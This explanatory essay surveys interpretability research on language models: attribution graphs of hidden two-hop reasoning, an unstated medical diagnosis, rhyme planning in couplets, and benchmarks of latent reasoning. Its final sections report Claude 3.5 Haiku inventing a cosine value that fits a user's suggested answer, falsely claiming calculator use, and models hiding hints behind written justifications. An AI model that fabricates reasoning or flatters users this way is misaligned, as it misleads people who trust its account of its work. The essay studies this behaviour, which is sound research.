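Because the swaps push features well beyond their normal levels, they show only that the model can use a state to find a capital, and that this route can then override everything else in the prompt. A critic could also object that people chose and labelled the California features, and that some of them might promote "Sacramento" for reasons unrelated to California.

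A test on another model helps with the second objection. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran the Dallas prompt through the open-weight model Gemma-3-4B without using transcoders or hand-made groups. For each layer, they had a matrix describing how a small change to the residual stream affects the output, averaged over many prompts. From this they calculated the direction in that layer that does most to make the model say "Texas", and another for "California". They then edited the residual stream vector h at the word "Dallas":

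h′ = h − (h · T) T + 4 |h · T| C

T and C are the directions for Texas and California, each scaled to length 1. The second term removes the part of h that points towards Texas, and the third adds four times that amount in the California direction. The rest of the vector, including any other information about Dallas, stays the same. Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 92% before the edit and "Sacramento" 89% after it. The researchers defined the California direction using only the word "California", so they could not have introduced the answer by grouping features too loosely.

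Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a larger experiment on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, trying swaps between all 50 states. They redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features from the same layers. But for each pair they counted the best result from several combinations of city, state and answer features. If a successful swap turns on the features for "Sacramento" directly, it is little evidence about whether the model uses California to get there. Lindsey and colleagues changed only the features for the state, so their five swaps are better evidence about the middle step than many of these 2,450.

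### The direct edges from Dallas

The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues write that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning in this example. Anthropic's less careful summary for general readers omits the shortcut and describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

The inhibition results are roughly what we would expect if both routes exist. Inhibiting Dallas, which feeds both routes, reduced "say Austin" to 0% of its original activation. Inhibiting Texas, which blocks only the two-step route, reduced it to 21%. The direct edge from Dallas may account for some of the remaining activation, though other features could also have contributed.

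These experiments can't show how much of the answer comes from each route. At −2 times their normal activation, the Texas features suppress "Austin" rather than just no longer supporting it, so the fall from 98% to 6% could greatly exaggerate how much Haiku normally depends on them.

Setting features to zero is a gentler test. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed a cluster of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that their software had labelled "Dallas Texas". The probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. The cluster mattered a good deal, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer. A shortcut could explain why "Austin" stayed ahead, and so could other Texas neurons that the software had not included in the cluster.

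There may be no correct way to divide credit for the answer between Texas and the shortcut. Imagine that "say Austin" activates only when its input is above 1.5, and that Texas and the shortcut each contribute 1. Removing either one turns the feature off, so both are necessary. If each contributed 2 instead, removing either one would leave the feature on, even though both were active. Evidence that the answer depends on Texas therefore doesn't show that the shortcut contributes nothing.

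A direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" may reflect a general association between the cities rather than a memorized answer. Both are large cities in the same state and often appear in the same texts, so "Dallas" might make "Austin" a little more likely whatever the question. The edge may also represent several steps in the original model, since a cross-layer transcoder can flatten them into one.

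The Dallas case shows that Haiku can reach the answer through an intermediate step, Texas, and that changing this step can change the answer, but not that Haiku would have failed without it. An intermediate step like this seems to be common in questions of this type, as *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found a supernode for it in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

### A diagnosis the prompt never mentions

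Lindsey and colleagues found another unstated intermediate step when Haiku answered a medical question. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt asks which one other symptom to check for. Haiku's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria, meaning protein in the urine.

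Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't contain the word, but features for preeclampsia were active before Haiku answered, including some that respond most strongly to the word. The pregnancy features were by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure. The pain, the headache and the liver results contributed less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two that Haiku was most likely to suggest.

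The graph also contained weaker candidates, especially gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This gave the researchers a rival diagnosis to watch for when they inhibited the preeclampsia features, again at −2 times their normal activation. Of the five groups of features for associated symptoms, four fell to 0% and the other to 37%. The features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders stayed at 98%. Haiku now suggested asking about decreased appetite, and explained that this would help confirm or rule out acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or a related disease.

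This is good evidence that the original answer depended on the preeclampsia features. If the model had linked pregnancy and high blood pressure directly to visual disturbances, inhibiting those features would not have changed the answer. The evidence is weaker than the Texas swaps because the researchers removed one diagnosis without inserting another. Loss of appetite is also a symptom of many illnesses, so the answer alone wouldn't indicate a gallbladder problem. Haiku's explanation makes the connection much clearer, although a model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer.

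The case is also easy, with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues give three further examples, and the graphs become harder to read as a chain of clinical reasoning. For a patient with a fever, confusion and a stiff neck, features for meningitis promote a question about a rash, which makes sense. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain promote a question about neck stiffness, but meningitis features are also active, even though meningitis is not a likely diagnosis.

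They are most doubtful about the last example, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Haiku suggests asking about chest pain, which is an excellent question. A doctor might ask it to help distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that more often causes severe chest pain.

The graph only partly supports the idea that Haiku did the same. Its heart failure features receive input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath, as they should. Its features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, so it is unclear why they are active. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model is comparing how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis, or whether it is influenced by the fact that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening.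 Haiku may just be strongly inclined to mention chest pain whenever a middle-aged man seems to have a heart problem, which would produce the same sensible question without any comparison of diagnoses.

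## Hidden two-step reasoning in other models and questions

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, one that takes two look-ups in a row. Researchers call the item that connects the two facts, here Texas, the bridge. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku covered only a few such questions, mostly about very familiar facts. They don't show whether other models reason the same way, or whether this happens with less familiar facts.

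### The same circuit in Gemma

Gemma-2 (2B) has a similar circuit. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features. The graph also had shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku's did. The paper calls Gemma-2 (2B) relatively weak, so the two-step route doesn't seem to require a very capable model.

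In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Ameen Patel, Max Zhang and Nathan Hu tested the same Gemma model on 100 prompts instead of one, such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". The bridge was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. To avoid labeling 100 graphs by hand, they had another language model, GPT-5 mini, write a short description of each important feature and sort the descriptions into supernodes. This produced a supernode for the correct state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. Of the other three, two contained suitable features that the software had failed to group, and one had none among its most influential features.

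The 97 is the number of graphs with a bridge supernode, not the number of correct answers, and Gemma got some of the prompts wrong. The count may also make the method look slightly better than it is. GPT-5 mini had the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers while it was grouping features, so it could easily have inferred that it should find Alabama. It was instructed to name groups only after what their features responded to, but language models don't always follow instructions.

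The interventions are better evidence. Setting the bridge features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This happened even on prompts that Gemma originally got wrong, which suggests that in some of those cases it had identified the right state but failed to retrieve its capital.

The larger Gemma-2-27B can also answer two-step questions that are implied only by examples. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested the model on lists of paired items with the last pair left incomplete. A list might run "Dallas, Austin, Oakland, Sacramento, Savannah", with no mention of states or capitals. The model needed more examples than it did for one-step puzzles, but it reached high accuracy with 20, and the paper reports signs that it represented the bridge before the answer.

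### Swapping the bridge in newer Claude models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic extended the swap experiments to newer deployed models. The researchers exchanged the amounts of two words' directions, a method much like the one in the MicroLens experiment on Gemma-3.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. The researchers repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer matching the new bridge became the model's top choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

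A swap can fail even when the model isn't taking a shortcut, because the method has only one direction per token. It handles a bridge badly if the name is several tokens long or if the model represents it in some other way. A successful swap could also mislead, if the direction for "spider" already contained a bit of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the bridge took effect a median of about 17% earlier, so the models seem to have used the bridge before they had the answer.

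The same edit also worked for different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, main language and continent to those for China. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 such swaps, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Either the models handle small numbers in some other way, or the method is bad at finding them.

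The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts to nearly zero, while its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. If shortcuts had been enough to answer these questions, many answers should have stayed correct, unless the removal also damaged the shortcuts.

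### Questions without shortcuts

This evidence doesn't show how often a model can answer two-hop questions when no shortcut is available. Researchers usually measure that by asking it many such questions and forbidding chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before its answer.

Early results were not encouraging. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave Llama 2 models more than 45,000 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested each hop separately:

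- For the first hop, they checked whether the model's activations pointed more towards Stevie Wonder than they did when the prompt described somebody else.
- For the second hop, they strengthened the internal signal for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the answer moved closer to the one the model gives when asked about his mother by name.

For some types of question, there was evidence of the two-step route in over 80% of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was strong only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but no better at the second.

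Shortcuts make even good results hard to interpret. For example, a prompt might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because she is American. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text. This filter would surely exclude the Dallas prompt.

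They then took the questions for which a model knew both single facts, and measured how many of the combined questions it answered correctly without writing anything first. The best models got 80% right when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A model's two-hop ability therefore depends on the type of bridge, and a demonstration that uses US states tests one of the easier types.

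In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) went further by training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts about fictional people. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them well when allowed to write out the steps. Without doing so, they failed to combine two made-up facts learned from separate documents, but they could succeed if one of the facts was real. That success is hard to attribute to memory, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to the answer.

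### The second hop comes too late

A model can evidently know two facts and still fail to put them together. The best-known explanation comes from Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who studied about 82,000 two-hop questions. One of their examples is "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is". When the model gets this right, it does roughly the following:

1. In the early layers, it works out at the word "Imagine" that the performer is John Lennon.
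2. Attention carries that information to the last word of the prompt.
3. Later layers combine Lennon with "spouse" to get Yoko Ono.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network has 32 layers, the MLP linking Lennon to Ono is in layer 10, and information about Lennon reaches the last word in layer 16. If the prompt had named Lennon, layer 10 could have made the link to Ono. Here, layer 10 has already run by the time the information arrives, and information can't travel back to earlier layers. The model gets the question wrong even though it has stored both facts, who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married.

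Biran and colleagues tested this with a technique they call back-patching. They copied the activations from a later layer, ran the prompt again and inserted the copy at an earlier layer, so that the early layers could process it. In up to 66% of the cases that a model had got wrong, at least one patch produced the right answer. That figure counts the best of many combinations of layers, so no single patch would correct two thirds of the failures. But it shows that the model often had the missing fact and did not use it in time.

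Writing the steps out helps for the same reason. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input to the next forward pass, so every layer can use it.

This also suggests why models can combine famous facts but not newly trained ones. The capital of Texas comes up often in pretraining text, and many of those passages only imply Texas. Training therefore rewards the model for looking up Austin from a Texas representation that forms halfway through the network, and the model may end up storing the fact in several layers. If every training example for a made-up fact names the fictional person, the model only needs to store the fact where it can use a name that is present from the first layer. It can then answer direct questions perfectly, but its later layers don't contain the fact for a second hop to use.

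On this account, a made-up fact followed by a real one should work, because the early layers can handle the made-up fact and the later layers already have the real one. Two made-up facts should fail, as they did. The account might also explain the gap between countries and years, since people write much more about what is true of France than about what is true of 1984.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found something similar in small transformers they trained from scratch. After very long training, the networks could combine facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions, but not facts they had only seen alone, which were never stored in the upper layers. This supports the explanation for large models but doesn't settle it, because the relevance of such small, specially trained networks is disputed.

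The order of the hops is also in doubt. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the assumption that models finish one hop in earlier layers before starting the next. If the answer sometimes appears before the bridge, a late second hop can't fully explain how the model got it. However, an early answer might come from a shortcut alongside the two-step route, like the direct link from Dallas to Austin. The Claude swaps fit the traditional order, and so does a longer calculation in Opus 4.5. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the model reached 21 about 71% of the way through its layers, 42 a little later and 49 only near the end.

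### Recent frontier models

The 2024 results are now well out of date. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" He chose facts with little connection to one another and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Many of the bridges were numbers, which seem to be the harder kind for models to use.

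GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Two later models did much better, especially when Greenblatt added filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

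Filler gives the model more token positions to work in, but it adds no layers and no information about the answer, and the model still has to answer immediately. Nobody knows exactly why it helps so much.

Gemini's scores are less certain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt had to prompt it to answer immediately, and he marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimates that the chance that written reasoning he couldn't see seriously inflated the result is slightly under 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so progress has not been steady. No model he tested did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

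Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas experiments, scored very low even on two-hop questions. It can get from Texas to Austin, and from the Byzantine Empire to Constantinople when researchers force it to, but it mostly can't use a person's age at death to find a chemical element. The Dallas circuit was real, but it was a poor guide to how well Haiku answers two-hop questions in general.

Newer models seem to have gone further still. In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that demanded an answer straight away. One chain starts with a city's airport and goes to the inventor whose name it bears, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Subramani made it longer by describing the city less and less directly:

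| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question. Subramani says the study wasn't systematic, and Astra could have skipped some steps. Still, its accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect if it were working through the steps and sometimes getting one wrong. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

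*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports a score of 100% on a lookup task with up to ten hops, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This task may test a different skill. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right, because it only had to match text, not recall anything. If the ten-hop task also supplies its facts, Astra's score is weak evidence that it can chain facts from memory.

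Language models don't automatically learn to follow links between facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general text. Each test prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of these other people. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and neither changing the wording nor making several changes to the architecture helped. Models apparently acquire two-hop reasoning with enough scale and training, and these models had barely begun to acquire it.

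It is unclear why Astra is so much better. One possibility is that it is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers more than once before choosing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was still treating this as a rumour in September 2026. Subramani thinks looping could explain the jump, because it would give a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. A late second hop needs another such chance, and looping resembles back-patching built into the model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also proposes looping as a remedy, arguing that a bridge worked out in later layers isn't in the form that the fact-finding layers learned to use. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent and not to looping, but he doesn't consider that an explanation.

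## Working backwards from a chosen end: a rhyme word and a suggested answer

In a two-hop question, a model uses its hidden step to choose the very next word. Rhyme is a way to test whether it can also prepare for a word further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and this first line:

> He saw a carrot and had to grab it,

When they took the likeliest token at each step, Haiku continued:

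> His hunger was like a starving rabbit

The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense after the first. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model might manage this:

- Improvisation: the model writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme. When it reaches the last word, it picks one that rhymes and fits what it has already written.
- Planning: before the line begins, the model comes up with a word to end on. It then writes a line that leads naturally to that word.

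The researchers expected the model to improvise. If it did, the graph would show features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word to promote "rabbit". We can't tell from the couplet alone whether the model improvised or planned ahead, because "rabbit" is easy to find at the last moment after "like a starving" and a carrot in the line above.

### Rabbit and habit on the newline

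The graph did not look as they expected. Important parts of it sat on the newline token, which comes after "grab it," and before the first word of the second line. The main path runs as follows:

1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline.
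3. Attention carries this information to the end of the second line, where it activates "say rabbit" features, which promote the word itself.

The full graph also has groups of features for earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

The rhyme must have helped bring up the second candidate, "habit", since carrots have nothing to do with habits. The rabbit features are weaker evidence of the rhyme's influence. They seem to be the ordinary ones that respond when the model reads about rabbits, not ones specific to planning, and the mention of a carrot in the first line might have been enough to activate them.

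A newline is a convenient place to keep such information. Because attention only works backwards, every position in the second line can read what is stored there but cannot change it. Lindsey and colleagues often found Haiku's important information stored on newlines, full stops and other punctuation in quite different tasks.

### Changing the candidates

The researchers then changed features at the newline in Haiku itself. In one set of tests, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and looked at how the model finished the line. In another, they let it write the whole second line again, and estimated how often each last word came up from 500 samples per test. This table gives the commonest results:

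| Change at the newline | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when Haiku rewrites the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress rabbit | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress rabbit and habit | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, several others 1% each |
| Suppress both, inject green | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
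| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The middle column shows that features at the newline strongly affect a word several tokens later. In the two rhyme tests, Haiku still named an animal that could be starving when the "it" rhyme was removed, but the animal no longer rhymed. It found animals that fitted the new sound when the "ee" rhyme was added.

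These results don't rule out improvisation. An improvising model also needs the rhyme sound, and might well store it on the newline. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" isn't decisive either, because the researchers set the rabbit features to −10 times their normal activation. Suppression that strong could make "rabbit" less likely as the last word whether or not the model had planned to use it.

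Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether it mattered where they made the change. They suppressed the rabbit and habit features and injected a green feature from another poem, trying this at one token at a time. The model became likely to say "green" only when they did this at the newline. The result makes more sense if later positions get the line's last word only from the newline. If the green feature simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active, injecting it should have worked at least as well at "starving", right before the last word.

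Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates the claim that steering works at only one position from the claim that this position is the newline. If the position were next to the rhyme word, the result would be compatible with improvisation, since steering there could push the output directly. The evidence for planning is that the position comes so long before the rhyme word. Jacopin also points out that the test used a single poem, and he didn't find the same newline effect on rhyme in four small open-weight models.

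### Writing towards the rhyme

The two hypotheses differ most clearly over the middle of the line, where the rhyme word should help select the words if Haiku plans but have no influence on them if it improvises.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, working back from the word "like". This graph included the same rabbit features on the newline. They promoted a group of features for comparisons ending in a noun, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Other features represented being near the end of a rhyming line. So the path runs from features for a word the model has not yet written to a phrase that can lead up to it.

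They then suppressed the rabbit features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". Calling hunger a habit doesn't require a simile, so "like" disappeared along with "rabbit". This is much better evidence of planning than a change in the last word alone, because the model also changed the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a similar effect on the intermediate words in larger open-weight models.

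However, "a powerful habit" is only one continuation of one half-written line, and the results in the last column of the table are less clear. When Haiku rewrote the whole line with "rabbit" suppressed, the share of lines ending in "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it", such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it", rose from 34% to 44%.

The "it" endings are hard to explain with the simple diagram, which has no planned-word features for them. A third of the lines ended in "it" before any intervention, and 30% still did after the researchers suppressed both known candidates. The transcoder may have missed a plan to end on "it", or Haiku may have improvised these lines, which would not be difficult because almost any short verb can come before "it".

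The green test gives the clearest evidence that the model writes towards a target. When the line already read "like a starving", Haiku could not easily end it on "green", and it sometimes added a noun to get there, as in "gremlin green". The three green endings in the table total 41%. When Haiku wrote the whole line itself, it ended on "green" 73% of the time, even though the researchers injected the feature at only a third of the strength. It also wrote lines that suited the word, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

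If injecting a green feature only made green things a more likely topic, the word "green" could have appeared anywhere in the line, and a preference for the last position would need further explanation.

### Twenty-five poems, and the half without a plan

To test whether this worked beyond the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems. It ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after the opening line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

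Neither new ending rhymes with "light". The injected word evidently overrode the rhyme that would normally determine the candidates, and the model still wrote a sensible line. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so either the researchers used a loose standard for success or an imperfect case got into their table. This ending suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

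The 70% is easy to misread as the share of poems that Haiku plans. It measures how often the model will use a target that somebody else has put there. The figure for plans of its own is lower: Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They offer two explanations for the rest:

- The cross-layer transcoder may have no features for the planned words. The model would then have a plan that the graph can't show.
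- The model may not always plan.

The injection test offers a little evidence on this. Steering worked in 70% of the 25 poems, while the researchers saw Haiku form a target in only half of the poems they examined. If the 25 poems were typical, steering worked in some where the researchers would have found no plan, so Haiku can probably write towards a target more often than they saw it form one. That fits either explanation, because a model may have an ability it doesn't always use.

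Haiku doesn't always represent a word before writing it. In another case, a user asked it to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Haiku wrote "BOMB", but the graph showed no sign that it had represented the word beforehand. Separate groups of features each promoted a letter or two, and their combined effect on the output happened to spell the word. About 10% of the time it could produce something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH", mistakes that would be strange if it had planned the whole word. The researchers had expected to find much the same kind of improvisation in the poem. This case makes the rabbit result more credible because it shows that the method doesn't find a plan everywhere.

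### The couplet again in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic returned to the couplet a year later with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two further language models to study Opus 4.6. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the final vector is close to the original.

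At the newline after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit again and again. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into vectors and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the model's own vector h at the newline only:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. When α was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

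This is useful support because the method uses no transcoder features and requires no grouping by hand. However, steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have edited the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the second model may not have rebuilt the vector accurately. The descriptions also contain false details about the text, so the researchers read them for repeated themes.

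Opus 4.6 may also have seen this couplet in training. Lindsey and colleagues had published it in March 2025, and the unedited model completed it with exactly the same line as Haiku. If it had seen the couplet, "rabbit" on the newline could come from remembering a famous example rather than working out a rhyme. The steering would still show that the newline affects the ending, but a new couplet would have been a better test of how the model arrived at its ending.

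### A square root and a cosine

In the couplet, Haiku chose its own ending. Lindsey and colleagues also studied what it does when a user suggests where a calculation should end. They asked about two similar expressions, each time adding that the user had worked the answer out by hand and got 4:

- floor(5 × √0.64)
- floor(5 × cos(23423))

The floor function rounds down to the nearest whole number. Haiku had to write out its reasoning step by step, and in both answers it gave the crucial intermediate value as 0.8. It then multiplied this by 5 to get 4 and told the user their calculation was right.

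The graph shows that Haiku computed the square root as its written steps described. Features for 64 and for taking a square root activated features for the square root of 64, which promoted the digit 8. Haiku's answer of 4 is correct.

Haiku can't work out the cosine of 23,423 radians in this way. When it had no suggested answer, it gave −0.8939 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out one that their method missed. They call this behavior bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true.

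With the suggested answer of 4, the model did make a calculation, but in the wrong direction. It needed a number x that would give the user's answer in the remaining steps:

floor(5x) = 4

This is true for any x from 0.8 up to, but not including, 1. The simplest choice is the one that makes the multiplication come out exactly:

5x = 4, so x = 4 / 5 = 0.8

The graph shows the same steps. Features for 4 came from the user's suggestion, and features for 5 came from the original question and from an earlier step where Haiku wrote that it would multiply the cosine by 5. These fed into features for dividing by 5, then into features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, and finally into features for saying "8", the next digit after "cos(23423) ≈ 0."

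The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct final answer is 3. Haiku wrote 0.8, which is the cosine rounded to one decimal place. Someone who saw only that line might think Haiku had made a decent estimate and got the wrong final answer only because of rounding, so Lindsey and colleagues had to look at how the model got the number.

### Removing the division and changing the suggestion

They first inhibited the groups of features in the graph one at a time, at −5 times their normal activation, and looked at which digit came after "0.". Before any change, the digit was 8 with 67% probability.

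Inhibiting either the group for 5 or the group for dividing by 5 made 4 the most likely digit, with a probability of at least 80% in each case. This fits the graph, because a model that still had the user's 4 but could no longer divide it might copy it instead. Inhibiting the features for 4 made 3 the most likely digit. Inhibiting the later groups, for 4 / 5 = 0.8 and for saying "8", also made 8 less likely, although inhibiting the group for saying "8" would do so however the model had reached that answer.

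Their other test needs no access to the model's activations. They kept the questions the same and changed the answer that the user claimed to have found:

| User's suggested answer | Value Haiku gave for the cosine | Haiku's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The cosine of 23,423 can't depend on what the user says, so at least three of these values must be wrong. In each row, the value is the user's answer divided by 5. This pattern rules out a rough but honest estimate much more firmly than the graph alone does. The third row is a little unsettling because Haiku reached the correct final answer through a false cosine, so a person checking only the result would have missed the error.

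For the square root, Haiku always found a root of 0.8 and a final answer of 4, whatever answer the user suggested. When the user suggested 1, it flagged the mismatch, repeated the calculation and gave 4. When the user suggested 2 or 3, it wrote that its original calculation was incorrect but still gave 4.

Neither test explains why Haiku used the suggestion. It could have guessed, as it did when given no suggestion, or said that it couldn't calculate the cosine. The features for 4 reach the later steps through attention, and the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the 4. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints might be responsible. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs,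 which is the kind of tool needed to answer this question.

Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine example somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear idea of what they would find. But other models also adjust their reasoning to fit a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. Probes on a model's activations before it wrote any reasoning could predict this behaviour about as well as a second language model that read the full reasoning. Probes alone can't show whether these models worked backwards as Haiku did.

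### Whether this is planning

The novelist Robin Sloan rightly argues in *Winter Garden* that planning ahead is consistent with predicting the next token, because nobody can choose a word sensibly without some idea of what might follow. So the rabbit result isn't evidence that Haiku does something other than next-token prediction. A model can predict the next token by improvising or by planning. Calling it planning adds the specific claim about mechanism that the model represents a later word and that this representation helps cause the words before it. Maar and colleagues use "implicit planning" in much the same way, for choosing a token in preparation for one the model predicts later.

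In this sense, the couplet does involve planning. Lindsey and colleagues go somewhat further and say that the model considers multiple alternatives. That is true if it means only that the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together. There is little sign that Haiku compares the two and decides between them at the newline. The newline's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so they were the same for all 500 lines that the model wrote without any intervention. Yet 34% of those lines ended in "habit" and 22% in "rabbit", so the final choice must have come later, as the model picked its words one by one. At the newline it had something more like a shortlist, and an opening such as "His hunger was like" then made one of the candidates much easier to end on.

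The cosine case is harder to call planning. The user supplied the target, and Haiku had already written down the remaining step, multiplying by 5, so internally it only had to find the missing number. One could describe this as solving a simple equation, and a person who did the same would arguably be fudging the answer rather than planning it.

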